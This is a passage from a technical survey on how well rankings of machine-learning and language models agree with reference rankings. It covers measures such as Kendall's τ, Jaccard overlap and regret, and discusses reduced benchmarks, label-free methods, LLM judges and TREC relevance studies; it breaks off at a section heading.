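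Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small differences harder to resolve. In the example with a two-point difference, the Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs raises the number of questions needed from about 960 to about 2,650.

The same problem arises when an evaluator tries many inexpensive tests and reports the one that best matches the reference. If 20 tests produce rankings of ten models that are unrelated to the reference, the highest τ among them averages about 0.46. To allow for this, the evaluator can repeatedly shuffle the reference ranking and record the highest τ among all 20 tests each time. The reported test's τ with the original reference should exceed nearly all of these values. Reporting the best J_k after checking many values of k requires the same correction.

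Correcting for multiple tests doesn't fix p-values that are already wrong. Afolabi and Lee scored the same model outputs in six ways and compared all 15 pairs of the resulting rankings. Three ways used one format of the correct answers and three used another. Within the first format, an average of 16.7% of model pairs were reversed, and they tested whether the other rates were higher than that average. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, six of the nine comparisons between formats were significant, with 26% to 36% of model pairs reversed.

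Their test treated the 120 pairs among the 16 models as independent, but each model appears in 15 pairs, so one model that moves far in the ranking can reverse many of them. For two unrelated rankings of 16 models, the share of reversed pairs has a standard deviation of 9.3 percentage points, twice the 4.6 points that independence would imply. The test also treated the 16.7% as exactly known, although it is an average of only three comparisons. The rates of 35% and 36% are far enough above 16.7% to be convincing, but the difference between 26% and 16.7% may not be significant once the test allows for these dependencies.

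## Experiments that try to recover a known ranking from limited data

Resampling shows how much a ranking might change, but researchers can check whether the ranking is right only if they know the correct order. They can set that order themselves in a simulation, or treat the order from a full benchmark as correct and try to reproduce it from fewer items.

### Estimating τ with the true ranking

An evaluator who has run one benchmark has only one ranking, so there is no second ranking to compare it with. Urbano and Marrero found a way to estimate its τ with the true ranking anyway. Let p be the probability that the benchmark has put a particular pair of models in the wrong order. Since τ is 1 minus twice the share of reversed pairs,

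expected τ = 1 − 2 × (average p over all pairs)

The pairs are not independent of one another, but this makes no difference to an average.

One method of estimating each p from the item scores is to use the one-sided p-value of the paired test described in the previous section as the probability of a reversal. For the two models that answered 71 and 69 of 100 questions correctly and got different results on 20 of them, t is 0.45 and p is 0.33. If a third model answers 61 correctly and also differs from each of the others on 20 questions, the probability of a reversal is 0.01 for the first and third models and 0.04 for the second and third. The average over the three pairs is 0.13, so the expected τ is 0.75. Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from the first and second models, whose scores are close. The expected τ_AP can be calculated from the same probabilities by giving more weight to pairs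 near the top.

Urbano and Marrero tested the method on their 30,000 simulated test collections, for which they could compare every estimated τ with the actual one. They had taken the search systems from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter.

The estimates of τ were off by about 0.065 on average with 10 search topics and 0.035 with 50, and the error levelled off at about 0.025 in the largest collections. If a collection with 50 topics has an estimated τ of 0.80, its actual τ might well be 0.76 or 0.84.

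The estimates also tended to be too high, especially in small collections; in large ones the bias was about 0.004. Urbano and Marrero tried four ways to estimate p. With very few topics, a normal distribution fitted by a method meant for small samples had the least bias. Resampling the topics had the most bias of the four. All four had smaller errors than the usual alternative, which is to split the topics in two, calculate τ between the halves and extrapolate to the full number of topics. One version of this method gave estimates about 0.055 too high at every collection size.

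The bias could be much larger on a leaderboard with many near-ties. If ten models are almost equally good, their observed order is nearly random, so its τ with the true ranking averages about 0. But their scores still differ by chance, and the method treats these differences as real. The estimated p for such pairs averages 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the estimated τ averages 0.5. The small bias in the simulations suggests that few of the search systems were this close.

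### How τ grows as a benchmark gets larger

*STRABLE* (2026) uses similar reasoning to examine how many datasets a benchmark needs. Its benchmark contains 108 tables with both text and numbers, and compares 445 pipelines, each combining a prediction model with a way of handling the text.

The calculation assumes that the datasets are independent draws from one population. Each pipeline's score on a dataset is its true average plus a random deviation, and these deviations are independent, normally distributed and equally variable for all pipelines. Let Δ be the true gap between two pipelines, σ the standard deviation of the deviations, and N the number of datasets. The probability that the benchmark reverses the pair is

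p = Φ(−Δ√N / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Averaging p over all pairs gives the expected τ for any N. If Δ is a fifth of σ, it takes 135 datasets to bring p down to 5%. A gap half as large takes four times as many.

When N is very large, only the order of the closest pair is still in doubt, and the expected τ approaches 1 exponentially at a rate that depends on the gap between them. The paper's estimates suggest that its benchmark is far from this stage.

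| Datasets | Expected τ with the true ranking | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.863 | 6.9% |
| 54 | 0.903 | 4.9% |
| 108 | 0.931 | 3.5% |

Each doubling of the number of datasets divides the share of reversed pairs by about 1.4, so halving that share takes four times as many datasets. A long list with many near-ties should produce this pattern, because each doubling resolves some pairs and leaves the closer ones unresolved. If this pattern continued, the benchmark would need about 430 datasets to reach a τ of 0.965.

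These values are extrapolations, since nobody knows the true ranking of the pipelines. The researchers repeatedly drew two non-overlapping sets of tables, ranked the pipelines on each set, and calculated τ between the two rankings. With 54 tables in each set, τ averaged about 0.86. They fitted a curve to the results for different set sizes and extended it to 108 tables.

*STRABLE* then converts agreement between two samples into agreement with the true ranking. Both samples contain errors, so they disagree with each other more than either disagrees with the true ranking. The ratio of sample-to-sample disagreement to sample-to-truth disagreement lies between 1 and 2. The paper uses 1.41, which it derives for lists where near-ties cause most of the disagreement. Over the full range of ratios, the expected τ between the ranking from 108 datasets and the true ranking would be between 0.90 and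 0.95.

The paper also covers pipelines that are not equally variable. Some suit particular kinds of table, so the difference between two pipelines can vary widely between tables. The chance of a reversal then depends on the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the difference. In the paper's example, the second-best pipeline trails the best by 0.05 on average. A weaker one trails by 0.20, but its difference from the best varies five times as much, so it is more likely than the second-best to beat the best by luck.

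Finding the best pipeline can take far fewer datasets than getting the whole order right. If the best pipeline leads the second by 0.04, the closest pair in the list is 0.01 apart, and the differences between pipelines are equally variable, finding the best takes about a sixteenth as many datasets. If the closest pair is the top two, it takes about as many as getting the whole order right.

These results apply to tables drawn from the same mix as the 108. When the researchers ranked the pipelines separately on the third of tables with the shortest text entries and the third with the longest, τ between the two rankings was only about 0.09. Someone who works only with long text would learn little from the overall ranking, however precisely the benchmark measured it.

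### Reproducing a full benchmark from part of it

Most experiments on shorter tests estimate the ranking from a subset of the reference benchmark, and the shared items raise the agreement. If a random subset contains a fraction f of the items, the typical difference between a model's subset score and its full score is √(1 − f) times the typical difference between its subset score and its true score. This factor is 0.97 for a 5% subset, so the shared items have little effect on the agreement, but it is 0.71 for a subset with half the items.

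A well-chosen subset may do better than a random one. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from computerised exams that choose each question based on how the candidate has done so far. The study used nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, drawn from five datasets of tasks such as summarising and translating.

They had full results for 21 models. In each round they set four models aside and used the other 17 to estimate the difficulty of every item. Each of the four then received items that matched its estimated ability, because results on items that are far too easy or too hard reveal little. They concentrated testing on neighbours in the ranking that the results had not yet separated, and stopped when all neighbours were clearly separated or the total budget, equivalent to 20 items per model, ran out.

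| Choice of items | Average τ with the full benchmark | Average reversed pairs, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fixed set of informative items | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Random | 0.62 | 1.14 |

The adaptive method used only 2% of the items, not counting the full runs of the 17 other models. Balkır and colleagues estimate that its savings offset those runs after about 70 further model evaluations per dataset.

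Its lead over the fixed set is small. Four models form only six pairs, so a difference of 0.04 in τ equals one reversed pair in about eight rankings. The two methods each did best on four of the nine combinations, and random choice did best on the remaining one.

The full benchmarks were also an imperfect reference, because they could not separate 26% of the pairs. If the order of those pairs were random, a method that got all the others right would average a τ of only 0.74. The real limit is higher, since the model that leads on the full benchmark is more likely than not to be better. Still, these pairs probably account for a good part of the gap between 0.75 and 1.

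The adaptive method can also report that two models are too close to call. It did so for 51% of the pairs and agreed with the full benchmark on 99% of the rest. For someone choosing between two models, this is more useful than a complete ranking with a τ of 0.75.

A fixed set of items can misrank models that weren't used to choose it. In another test, Balkır and colleagues chose the items using models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked one model each from Mistral, Qwen and Amazon. The fixed set reproduced the order perfectly on five of the nine combinations, but its average τ was −0.27 and −0.33 on the two that used TruthfulQA. The adaptive method scored 0.57 and 0.87 on those two. The test shows that such failures happen, but three models are too few to estimate how often.

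*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* also chooses a fixed set of questions, but predicts the full score instead of averaging the answers. Its largest source of data was a public leaderboard with results for 448 models on seven benchmarks. The researchers used 15, 30 or 50 of the models to select 5%, 10% or 15% of the questions, and tested the predictions on the remaining models. They repeated this with five random divisions of the models.

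The selection method adds one question at a time, choosing one whose results are closely related to the total score but overlap little with those of the questions already chosen. A regression then learns a weight for each question and, in the more successful version, each pair of questions. With 30 or 50 models to learn from, this method had smaller errors and higher τ and ρ than earlier ones on benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. It did less well with 15. Earlier methods also improved when the researchers kept the questions those methods had chosen and replaced only the final step with a regression, so part of the gain comes from how the new method combines the answers.

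The best models are the hardest to rank. The regression pulls predictions towards the middle, so they are too high for very weak models and too low for very strong ones. When a model answers every selected question correctly, the regression also has no data on how much better it might be. The paper therefore advises against using these subsets for models much stronger or weaker than those used to build them, which rules out many newly released models. The high overall τ does not show that the best models are ranked correctly, because it includes many pairs that are easy to order.

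### When a smaller test predicts better than a larger one

Heineman and colleagues wanted to know which of 25 collections of training text would produce the best language model with a billion parameters. Their reference ranking was the order of 25 such models, one trained on each collection, and their estimated ranking was the order of much smaller models trained on the same collections. They found subsets that did better than the full benchmark, which was possible because the full benchmark was not their reference.

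In one experiment, researchers computed a signal-to-noise ratio for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and the noise is how much a model's score fluctuates near the end of its training. Ranking the models on only the 16 subjects with the highest ratios put 2.6 percentage points more pairs of models in the right order than using all 57. That is about 8 more of the 300 pairs, and it raises τ by about 0.05. On a test generated by a language model, using six of the subtasks instead of the full test increased the share of correctly ordered pairs by 5 percentage points, which raises τ by 0.10.

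Heineman and colleagues define pairwise accuracy using the same test for small and large models, so removing subjects also changes the large-model reference. The gain shows that the remaining subjects order the training collections more consistently across model sizes, but not that the small models now predict the large models' order on all of MMLU. Heineman and colleagues also checked the result after adding each subject, so part of the gain may come from picking a good stopping point afterwards.

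They suggest that low ratios may reveal poor questions. Another project had found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors, and 10 of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. This is only weak evidence, because two random sets of 20 subjects would share 7 on average and at least 10 about 7.5% of the time.

The way a test is scored can matter more than its length. On a set of maths problems, the ranking of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the order of 51% of pairs of larger models, which is no better than chance. Models this small solve very few such problems, so differences in their number of correct answers are mostly luck. Heineman and colleagues then scored the models by how much probability they gave to the correct answer, which raised the share of pairs predicted correctly to 90% and τ from 0.02 to 0.80.

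### The noise ceiling

Two short tests of the same ability will disagree somewhat, because each ranks the models partly by luck. The *noise ceiling* is the highest agreement we can expect between rankings based on a limited number of items. A τ of 0.7 is disappointing if the ceiling is 0.95, but as high as we can expect if the ceiling is 0.7.

Errors in the reference ranking also limit the agreement a method can reach with it. When Heineman and colleagues averaged only the large models' scores over the last five saved versions of each model, pairwise accuracy on their 30-task average rose from 68.9% to 69.5%. Averaging the small models' scores too raised it to 71.3%.

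Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) used such a ceiling in *BenchBrowser*. Their tool searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for questions that match a description, such as knowledge of Hinduism. They tested whether the questions it found ranked eight models in the same order as a specialised benchmark on the subject. A simple comparison would be unfair if the search found few questions, because a short test gives a noisy ranking whatever it measures.

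They therefore drew 50 random subsets of the specialised benchmark, each with as many questions as the search had found. They calculated the average τ between these subsets and the full benchmark, which serves as the ceiling, and the average τ between the subsets and the questions the search found. A large gap suggests that those questions measure something different from the benchmark. The gap was small for some descriptions and large for others. On Hinduism, models that did best on a multiple-choice test could fall almost to last place when asked to complete passages of text.

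This ceiling is somewhat too high because it compares a short test with a long one that contains it, while the other average compares two separate short tests. If the ceiling is 0.80, *STRABLE*'s ratio of 1.41 implies a τ of only about 0.72 between two separate samples of that size from the same benchmark. A difference of 0.08 could therefore arise even if the search had found equivalent questions. The τ between two separate subsets of equal size is a fairer ceiling, and Diddee and colleagues report it as an additional check.

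When the estimated ranking comes from a subset of the reference benchmark, the natural ceiling is the agreement between random subsets of the same size and the full benchmark. The random subsets share as many items with the full benchmark as the chosen subset does, so this overlap gives the chosen subset no advantage in the comparison.

Namjoo and colleagues used this baseline in *Judging by the Cover* for their pruned version of TruthfulQA, whose ranking had a ρ of 0.915 with the full test. Random subsets had an average ρ of 0.961, with a spread of 0.034, so almost half of the fall from 1 to 0.915 comes from having fewer questions rather than from removing those particular ones.

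The remaining 0.046 is 1.35 times the spread. If the spread is a standard deviation and the values are roughly normal, about one random subset in 11 would have a ρ this low. The pruned test may rank the models differently, but this comparison alone is weak evidence that it does. Values of ρ close to 1 are usually skewed, so counting the random subsets that scored 0.915 or less would be better.

*STRABLE* uses the same baseline to check whether its ranking holds in each of eight fields, such as health or energy. The ranking from its ten education tables had a τ of 0.54 with the full ranking, which is at the edge of what random sets of ten tables produce. The six food tables had a τ of 0.27, below the 95% range for random sets of six. This may be because the food tables contain varied product reviews. However, if the eight fields are treated as independent, there is an 18% chance that at least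 one would fall below its range by luck.

### When the reference cannot say which models lead

Rankings are often least certain at the top, where strong models have similar scores. *SOTA or Luck?* gives each model a range of plausible ranks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks. It places 13 models in the leading tier, whose members the benchmark cannot reliably separate, so the published top three depends partly on luck.

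This makes J_k hard to interpret for any k below 13. In the extreme case, all 13 models are equally good and every other model is clearly worse. A second benchmark of the same kind and size would then rank the 13 in a new random order, so J_k between the two benchmarks would be low even though neither ranking contains an avoidable error.

| k | Average J_k between the two benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
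| 3 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 13 | 1 |

The 13 models probably differ somewhat, so the real averages would be higher for small k. But J_13 would fall below 1 if some models just outside the tier are nearly as good as those inside it.

A ranking from a large subset of the same 500 tasks would have a higher J_3 with the published ranking than one from new tasks, but only because both rankings would share some of the same chance results. The extra agreement would not help a company choose which three models to try.

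An evaluator can avoid some of this by setting k to the size of the leading tier, here 13. For a shorter list, counting how many of the estimated top k belong to the reference's leading tier makes more sense. If the estimated top three are all among the 13, there is no good reason to call the shortlist wrong based on the reference, even if J_3 is 0.

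## Tests of methods that rank models with few or no labels

A developer choosing among existing models may have plenty of new data but no correct answers, or *labels*, to test the models against, because labelling requires experts or the outcomes have not happened yet. Several methods try to rank models anyway, often by comparing the models' predictions with one another.

Researchers test such a method on labelled data, with all or most of the labels hidden from it. The method produces the estimated ranking. The researchers then use the labels to calculate each model's accuracy, which gives the reference ranking. Both rankings use the same inputs, so high agreement means the method could have replaced the labelling of this data, though it may do worse on other data.

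### Choosing which inputs to label

In *Measuring Discrimination to Boost Comparative Testing for Multiple Deep Learning Models*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2021) ranked 80 image classifiers from GitHub. Of these, 28 classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), 25 classify clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and 27 classify animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). Each dataset has 10,000 test images, but the evaluator could label only 35 to 180 of them. Choosing these images at random wastes most of the labelling effort, since a model with 99% accuracy misclassifies only about two of 180 random digits.

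Their method, SDS, looks for images that separate good models from bad ones:

1. Take the models' most common prediction for each image as its provisional label.
2. Rank the models by how often they match the provisional labels, and pick out the top 27% and the bottom 27%.
3. Score each image by the share of the top group that matches its provisional label, minus the share of the bottom group that does.
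4. Label a random selection from the quarter of images with the highest scores, and rank the models by their accuracy on it.

Meng and colleagues report ρ and J_10 as their main results, and J_1, J_3 and J_5 as a check. These are the averages over 50 runs with 180 labels:

| Dataset | ρ, random images | ρ, SDS | J_10, random images | J_10, SDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
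| Fashion-MNIST | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

With random images, ρ is higher on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST, but J_10 is lower. This is probably because MNIST has a few weak models that would rank near the bottom on any test, while most of the others have accuracies between 98.6% and 99.6%. Two top tens chosen at random would have an average J_10 between 0.22 and 0.26, so the J_10 values are less impressive than they look.

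For each dataset and each of six numbers of labels, Meng and colleagues used a Wilcoxon rank-sum test to compare the 50 values of ρ from SDS with the 50 from a rival method, and did the same for J_10. They counted a win for SDS only if p was below 0.05 and the effect size, Cliff's delta, was above 0.147. Cliff's delta is the share of pairs of runs in which SDS does better minus the share in which it does worse, so without ties this threshold means that SDS does better in at least 57% of the pairs. SDS beat random selection in all 18 comparisons on ρ and in 16 of the 18 on J_10, and tied in the other two. The 50 runs differ only in which images the methods selected, so the tests show that the advantage would hold for another draw of images, but not whether it would hold for other models or datasets.

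In a side experiment that mattered more for later work, they ranked the models by how often each one matched the provisional labels, using no true labels. Averaged over the three datasets, SDS needed more than about 105 true labels to do better than this ranking.

### Ranking models without any labels

*LaF* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) also builds on majority voting. It discards every input on which all the models agree, since these inputs can't separate the models, and uses the majority vote as a first guess at the remaining labels. It then estimates how difficult each input is and how reliable each model is using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the labels from these estimates and improving the estimates from the guessed labels. Finally, it ranks the models by their estimated reliability.

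LaF was tested on 165 models for images, text and program code, with results reported as ρ, tau-b and J_k for k = 1, 3, 5 and 10. Three of the datasets had 20 models each and came with both the original test data and shifted data from new sources, such as wildlife cameras in new places or reviews by new customers. The spread in the table is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst models.

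| Data | Spread, in points | ρ | J_1 | J_3 | J_5 | J_10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos, original | 1.5 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Wildlife photos, shifted | 11.5 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Amazon reviews, original | 1.2 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Amazon reviews, shifted | 1.0 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Java programs, original | 22.7 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
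| Java programs, shifted | 24.4 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The highest ρ, 0.96, came from LaF's ranking on the shifted Java programs, which put the wrong model first. LaF found the right top ten, but none of its top three were among the true top three, so the model it ranked first was actually between fourth and tenth. On the shifted Amazon reviews, ρ was only 0.71, but LaF correctly identified the best model and the best five.

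These successes and failures matter more when the models differ more in performance. On the shifted reviews, choosing the worst model instead of the best would have lowered performance by only one percentage point. A wrong choice among the Java models could lower it far more.

LaF also ranked the models much better than labelling a few reviews did. With 180 labels, SDS reached a ρ of only 0.48 on the original Amazon data. This is unsurprising because, if two models get different results on 10% of reviews, the standard error of their difference in accuracy on 180 random reviews is about 2.4 points, twice the gap between the best and worst models. LaF, by contrast, used the models' predictions on all 46,950 reviews.

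Hu and colleagues test whether each estimated ranking is unrelated to the reference ranking, and treat p < 0.05 as a sign that the two are "strongly correlated". With 20 models, a ρ of about 0.45 or a τ of about 0.33 is enough to reach that threshold, and at a τ of 0.33 the two rankings order a third of the model pairs differently.

Voting fails when most models make the same mistakes. Hu and colleagues also tested 30 digit classifiers on distorted images. Under the strongest elastic distortion, which bends the digits out of shape, accuracies ranged from 12% to 71%, and LaF's ranking had a ρ of −0.45. Labelling 30 to 180 random images gave an average ρ of 0.96, because the models' accuracies differed so much that a small sample could separate them. LaF mostly worked well when the models' average accuracy was above 50%. Without labels, a developer can't be sure this condition holds, so it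 makes sense to label a few dozen random inputs as a check, even when using a label-free method.

### Choosing among old failure-prediction models

Lyu and colleagues studied a case in which the labels arrive too late. Data-centre operators normally replace their failure-prediction models with newly trained ones as the data change, and the researchers asked whether a discarded model might do better on the next batch of data.

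Lyu and colleagues used 28 days of data on computing jobs at Google, 36 months of disk records from the storage company Backblaze and eight weeks of data on jobs at Alibaba. They trained one model on the first half of each dataset and another after each later period. The candidates for a given period were all the models trained so far, so their number grew from one to 14 at Google, 18 at Backblaze and four at Alibaba. The researchers did this separately for logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and neural networks.

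The oracle ranks the candidates by their AUC on the new period, using the true outcomes. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-failure. Accuracy would be almost useless here because only about 1% of the Google jobs failed, so a model that never predicted a failure would be about 99% accurate.

Six methods tried to reproduce the oracle's ranking. LaF and a method based on the models' confidence used no labels. The other four used outcomes from earlier periods, and two of them did best overall:

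- The *revised similarity method* finds the past period whose data most resemble the new data, and ranks the models by their AUC in that period.
- The *revised recency method* ranks the models by their AUC in the latest completed period. It can't fairly test the newest model, whose training data include that period, but moves it to the top if the second-newest model comes first.

Lyu and colleagues repeated all their tests with 100 random seeds and grouped methods whose results did not differ significantly. In the table, "beat the newest model" means the method's top-ranked model had a significantly higher AUC than the newest model.

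| Data and type of model | Best group on τ | Best group on J_3 | Beat the newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, neural network | similarity | neither | similarity |
| Google, decision tree | similarity | similarity | neither |
| Backblaze, random forest | similarity | similarity | neither |
| Backblaze, decision tree | similarity | both | recency |
| Backblaze, logistic regression | both | both | both |

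The best group of methods differs between τ and J_3 in two of these rows. For neural networks at Google, the similarity method was in the best group on τ but not on J_3. For decision trees at Backblaze, the recency method was in the best group on J_3 but not on τ.

An operator who will use only one of the old models would care about the last column, because getting more of the others in the right order doesn't help. For decision trees at Backblaze, the similarity method was in the best group on both measures, but its first choice was not significantly better than the newest model, while the recency method's first choice was.

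J_3 is also hard to compare across periods because the number of candidates changes. With two or three candidates it is always 1, and with four it can't be below 0.5. With 18 candidates, random rankings would give an average J_3 of about 0.11. Lyu and colleagues left Alibaba out of the J_3 results for this reason, but the early periods at Google and Backblaze have the same problem.

### What "strong" agreement means

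Lyu and colleagues call τ weak up to 0.3, moderate above 0.3 and up to 0.6, and strong above 0.6, a scale they took from a study of software defect prediction. Without ties, 35% of pairs are reversed at τ = 0.3 and 20% at τ = 0.6. An operator who needs 90% of pairs in the correct order needs a τ of at least 0.8, so a "strong" ranking may still be inadequate.

Labels such as "strong" also don't depend on the number of candidates. A random order of four candidates has a one-in-six chance of reversing at most one of the six pairs, which gives a τ of at least 0.67 and counts as "strong". With 14 candidates, the chance of a "strong" τ is only about 0.1%.

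The study uses the same adjectives for Kendall's W, which measures how consistently a method ranks the models across the 100 seeds. But W is directly related to ρ, not τ. For 100 rankings without ties, a W of 0.6 means that the average ρ between two of them is just under 0.6. If the scores are roughly normal, that corresponds to a τ of about 0.42, which is moderate on the study's scale. Most methods had a W above 0.6, although LaF's rankings of the logistic regression models at Backblaze were only weakly consistent. A method with a high W can still rank the models incorrectly. Reporting the share of reversed pairs, without adjectives, would be clearer.

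### Language-model judges without correct answers

Free-text answers are expensive to label, so evaluators often have one language model grade another's. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows when such grades can recover the true ranking even if the judge's quality is unknown.

With pass-or-fail grades, the answer is encouraging. Suppose the judge passes a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, and these are the same for every model. If a model answers a share q of the questions correctly, its expected pass rate is

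b + (a − b)q

If a judge is more likely to pass a correct answer (probability a) than a wrong one (probability b), a better model has a higher pass rate, so enough questions will reveal the true order. A poor judge needs more questions because it narrows the gaps between models. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.4, a gap of 20 points in true accuracy shrinks to 6 points in the pass rate.

With three or more grades, this can fail. Suppose a judge gives model P a grade of 1 on 90% of its answers and 2 on the rest, and gives model Q a grade of 1 on 60% and 3 on the rest. If the judge is always right, Q is better, with an average of 1.8 against 1.1. But the judge might be harsh, grading 90% of the answers that deserve a 2 as 1 and all others correctly. Then every answer from P could deserve a 2, which would make P better, with an average of 2 against 1.8. Both judges would produce the same grades, so adding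 more questions would not show which judge we have.

Vossler and colleagues give each model a range of possible ranks that allows for uncertainty about the judge. They tested this on 19 models, using two weaker models as judges and withholding the reference answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the usual bootstrap, which resamples only the questions, gave a ranking with a ρ of 0.88, but its 95% intervals contained the true rank of only 47% of the models. The new intervals contained all the true ranks, and ρ was 0.94. On another exam, GPQA, ρ was slightly lower with the new method (0.916 against 0.922), but the share of true ranks inside the intervals rose from 56% to 89%. So ρ can be high, and almost the same for two methods, even when one of them greatly understates the uncertainty. Because wider intervals are more likely to contain the true rank, their width needs reporting too.

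### Agreement with a reference that is also label-free

Some studies of label-free methods also use no labels to check the final rankings. In *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, Robertson (2025) scored about 30 versions of language-model agents on each of three tasks. The scores depend on how well a judge model can tell whether two responses came from the same agent. Robertson then fitted a simple model from *item response theory*, a family of models from educational testing. In this simple model, an agent's score on an item is roughly the agent's ability minus the item's difficulty. Robertson could then estimate the ranking from a third of the scores.

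On summaries of medical papers, the ranking from a third of the method's scores had a ρ of 0.972 and a τ of 0.890 with the ranking from all of its scores. Because both rankings come from the same method, these figures don't measure whether the best agents rank first.

The study includes a separate check, using agents known to be faithful or problematic. On the medical summaries, the faithful agent scored higher in 97% of the pairs that matched one of each kind. On peer reviews of research papers, this fell to 65%, where chance would give 50%. The cheaper ranking still closely reproduced the full ranking on the peer reviews (ρ = 0.950), but the full ranking was itself poor at separating the two kinds of agent.

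### A high ρ and the wrong winner

van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, report ρ, top-1 identification and regret together. They estimated how often people preferred each of eight language models' responses, using a small number of human labels and an automatic evaluator's scores for all the responses. The reference was the ranking from all the human labels. They repeated the experiment with 200 random selections of labels and averaged over several evaluators.

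The "raw" method in the table uses the evaluator's scores without rescaling them and corrects for their average error. The "calibrated" method first uses the labels to rescale the scores. Regret is in percentage points of the human win rate.

| Labels | Method | ρ | Best model found | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Labels only | 0.61 | 32% | 3.0 |
| 25 | Calibrated | 0.60 | 34% | 2.8 |
| 100 | Labels only | 0.85 | 49% | 0.7 |
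| 100 | Calibrated | 0.85 | 48% | 0.7 |
| 400 | Labels only | 0.94 | 63% | 0.2 |
| 400 | Calibrated | 0.94 | 65% | 0.2 |
| 400 | Raw | 0.58 | 42% | 3.1 |

With 400 labels and calibration, ρ was 0.94, but the top-ranked model was the wrong one 35% of the time. Both can be true because a ρ of 0.94 among eight models allows two or three swaps between neighbours, and one of those swaps may involve the top two. The average regret across all cases was 0.2 points, so when the wrong model was chosen, it was on average roughly half a point worse than the best one.

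Top-1 identification can also be misleading. The raw method with 400 labels found the best model 42% of the time, compared with 34% for the calibrated method with 25 labels, but the raw method's regret was slightly higher. When it chose the wrong model, that model scored about 5.3 points below the best one on average, compared with about 4.3 points for the calibrated method.

The automatic evaluator added very little here. Human labels alone did almost as well as the calibrated method at every sample size, and much better than the raw scores.

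### When to measure the cost of a wrong choice

If someone will use the ranking to pick one model, regret should be the main result, with τ or ρ as background. Regret measures the loss from that choice in the units of the score, so the developer can weigh it against the price of more labels. In the human-preference experiment, going from 25 labels to 100 reduced regret by 2.3 points of win rate, and the next 300 labels reduced it by only another 0.5. Over the same steps, ρ rose from 0.61 to 0.85 to 0.94, but a developer can't tell from those values when to stop adding labels.

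Regret needs a baseline, because any method has low regret when the candidates are nearly equal. One baseline is a random choice, whose expected regret is the best model's score minus the candidates' average score. Another is what the developer would do without the method, such as using the newest model in a data centre. A method that can't beat these baselines isn't worth using, even if its τ is high.

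The average can also hide cases where a label-free method that usually picks a nearly optimal model picks a terrible one, which may happen when most of the candidates share an error. Researchers should therefore report the largest losses as well. The score also has to reflect what the developer cares about, because two failure-prediction models can have the same AUC but raise very different numbers of false alarms at the threshold an operator uses.

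Agreement measures remain the better choice when nobody knows what decision the ranking will be used for. For example, readers of a public leaderboard may be unable to use the top model because of its price or licence, and will then compare models further down. The regret of choosing the first model is irrelevant to these readers, who care about the order of the others.

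## Studies that compare automatic judgments with human judgments

When scoring systems requires human judgment, an evaluator can use a language model instead and check whether its judgments rank the systems in the same order as human judgments do. Search-engine research has the longest record of such checks because its researchers had studied disagreement between human judges for decades before language models could judge.

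### How TREC ranks search systems

TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a yearly evaluation run by NIST. Every system searches the same documents for the same queries, which TREC calls topics, and returns a ranked list for each query. There are far too many documents to judge them all, so for each query the organisers pool the highest-ranked documents from every system, for example the top 20. A human assessor then judges whether each pooled document is relevant. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant.

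In early rounds, the assessors marked each document as relevant or not. Many recent rounds use four grades, from 0 for a passage unrelated to the query to 3 for one devoted to answering it. A formula turns the judgments into a score for each system on each query, and each system's average score over the queries determines its rank. One common formula, average precision, treats documents as either relevant or not and rewards systems that list the relevant ones first. Another, nDCG, also gives more credit for higher grades. A number after its name is the depth, so nDCG@20 covers the first 20 results.

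Scores from an information retrieval test have little meaning on their own. According to *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a set of slides by the NIST researcher Ellen Voorhees, such tests are meant to compare systems, so disagreement between judges matters only if it changes the comparison.

### Changing the human judge

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether using different assessors' relevance judgments changes the ranking of retrieval systems. She had three independent sets of judgments for each of 48 topics from the fourth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-4). Choosing one assessor's judgments for each topic gives 3⁴⁸ possible complete sets. She ranked the systems by average precision under many of these sets and correlated the rankings.

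The assessors in the original study often disagreed. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the experiment on newer data, puts the overlap between their judgments at around 0.4, where 1 means complete agreement. Yet the rankings hardly changed. NIST gives a mean τ of 0.938, which means that changing the assessors reversed about 3% of the pairs of systems. Results were similar with other queries, scoring formulas and types of assessor. Parry and colleagues list a somewhat lower correlation, 0.890, for the original study, which also covered TREC-6.

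Part of this agreement comes from the design. Two sets of judgments drawn at random have the same assessor on about a third of the topics. The extra assessors judged only a sample of each pool, and the original judgments were used for the rest. Two separate judges would probably agree a little less. All the rankings used the same topics, so the figure measures only the effect of changing the judge. New topics could change the order much more.

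### How a τ of 0.9 became a threshold
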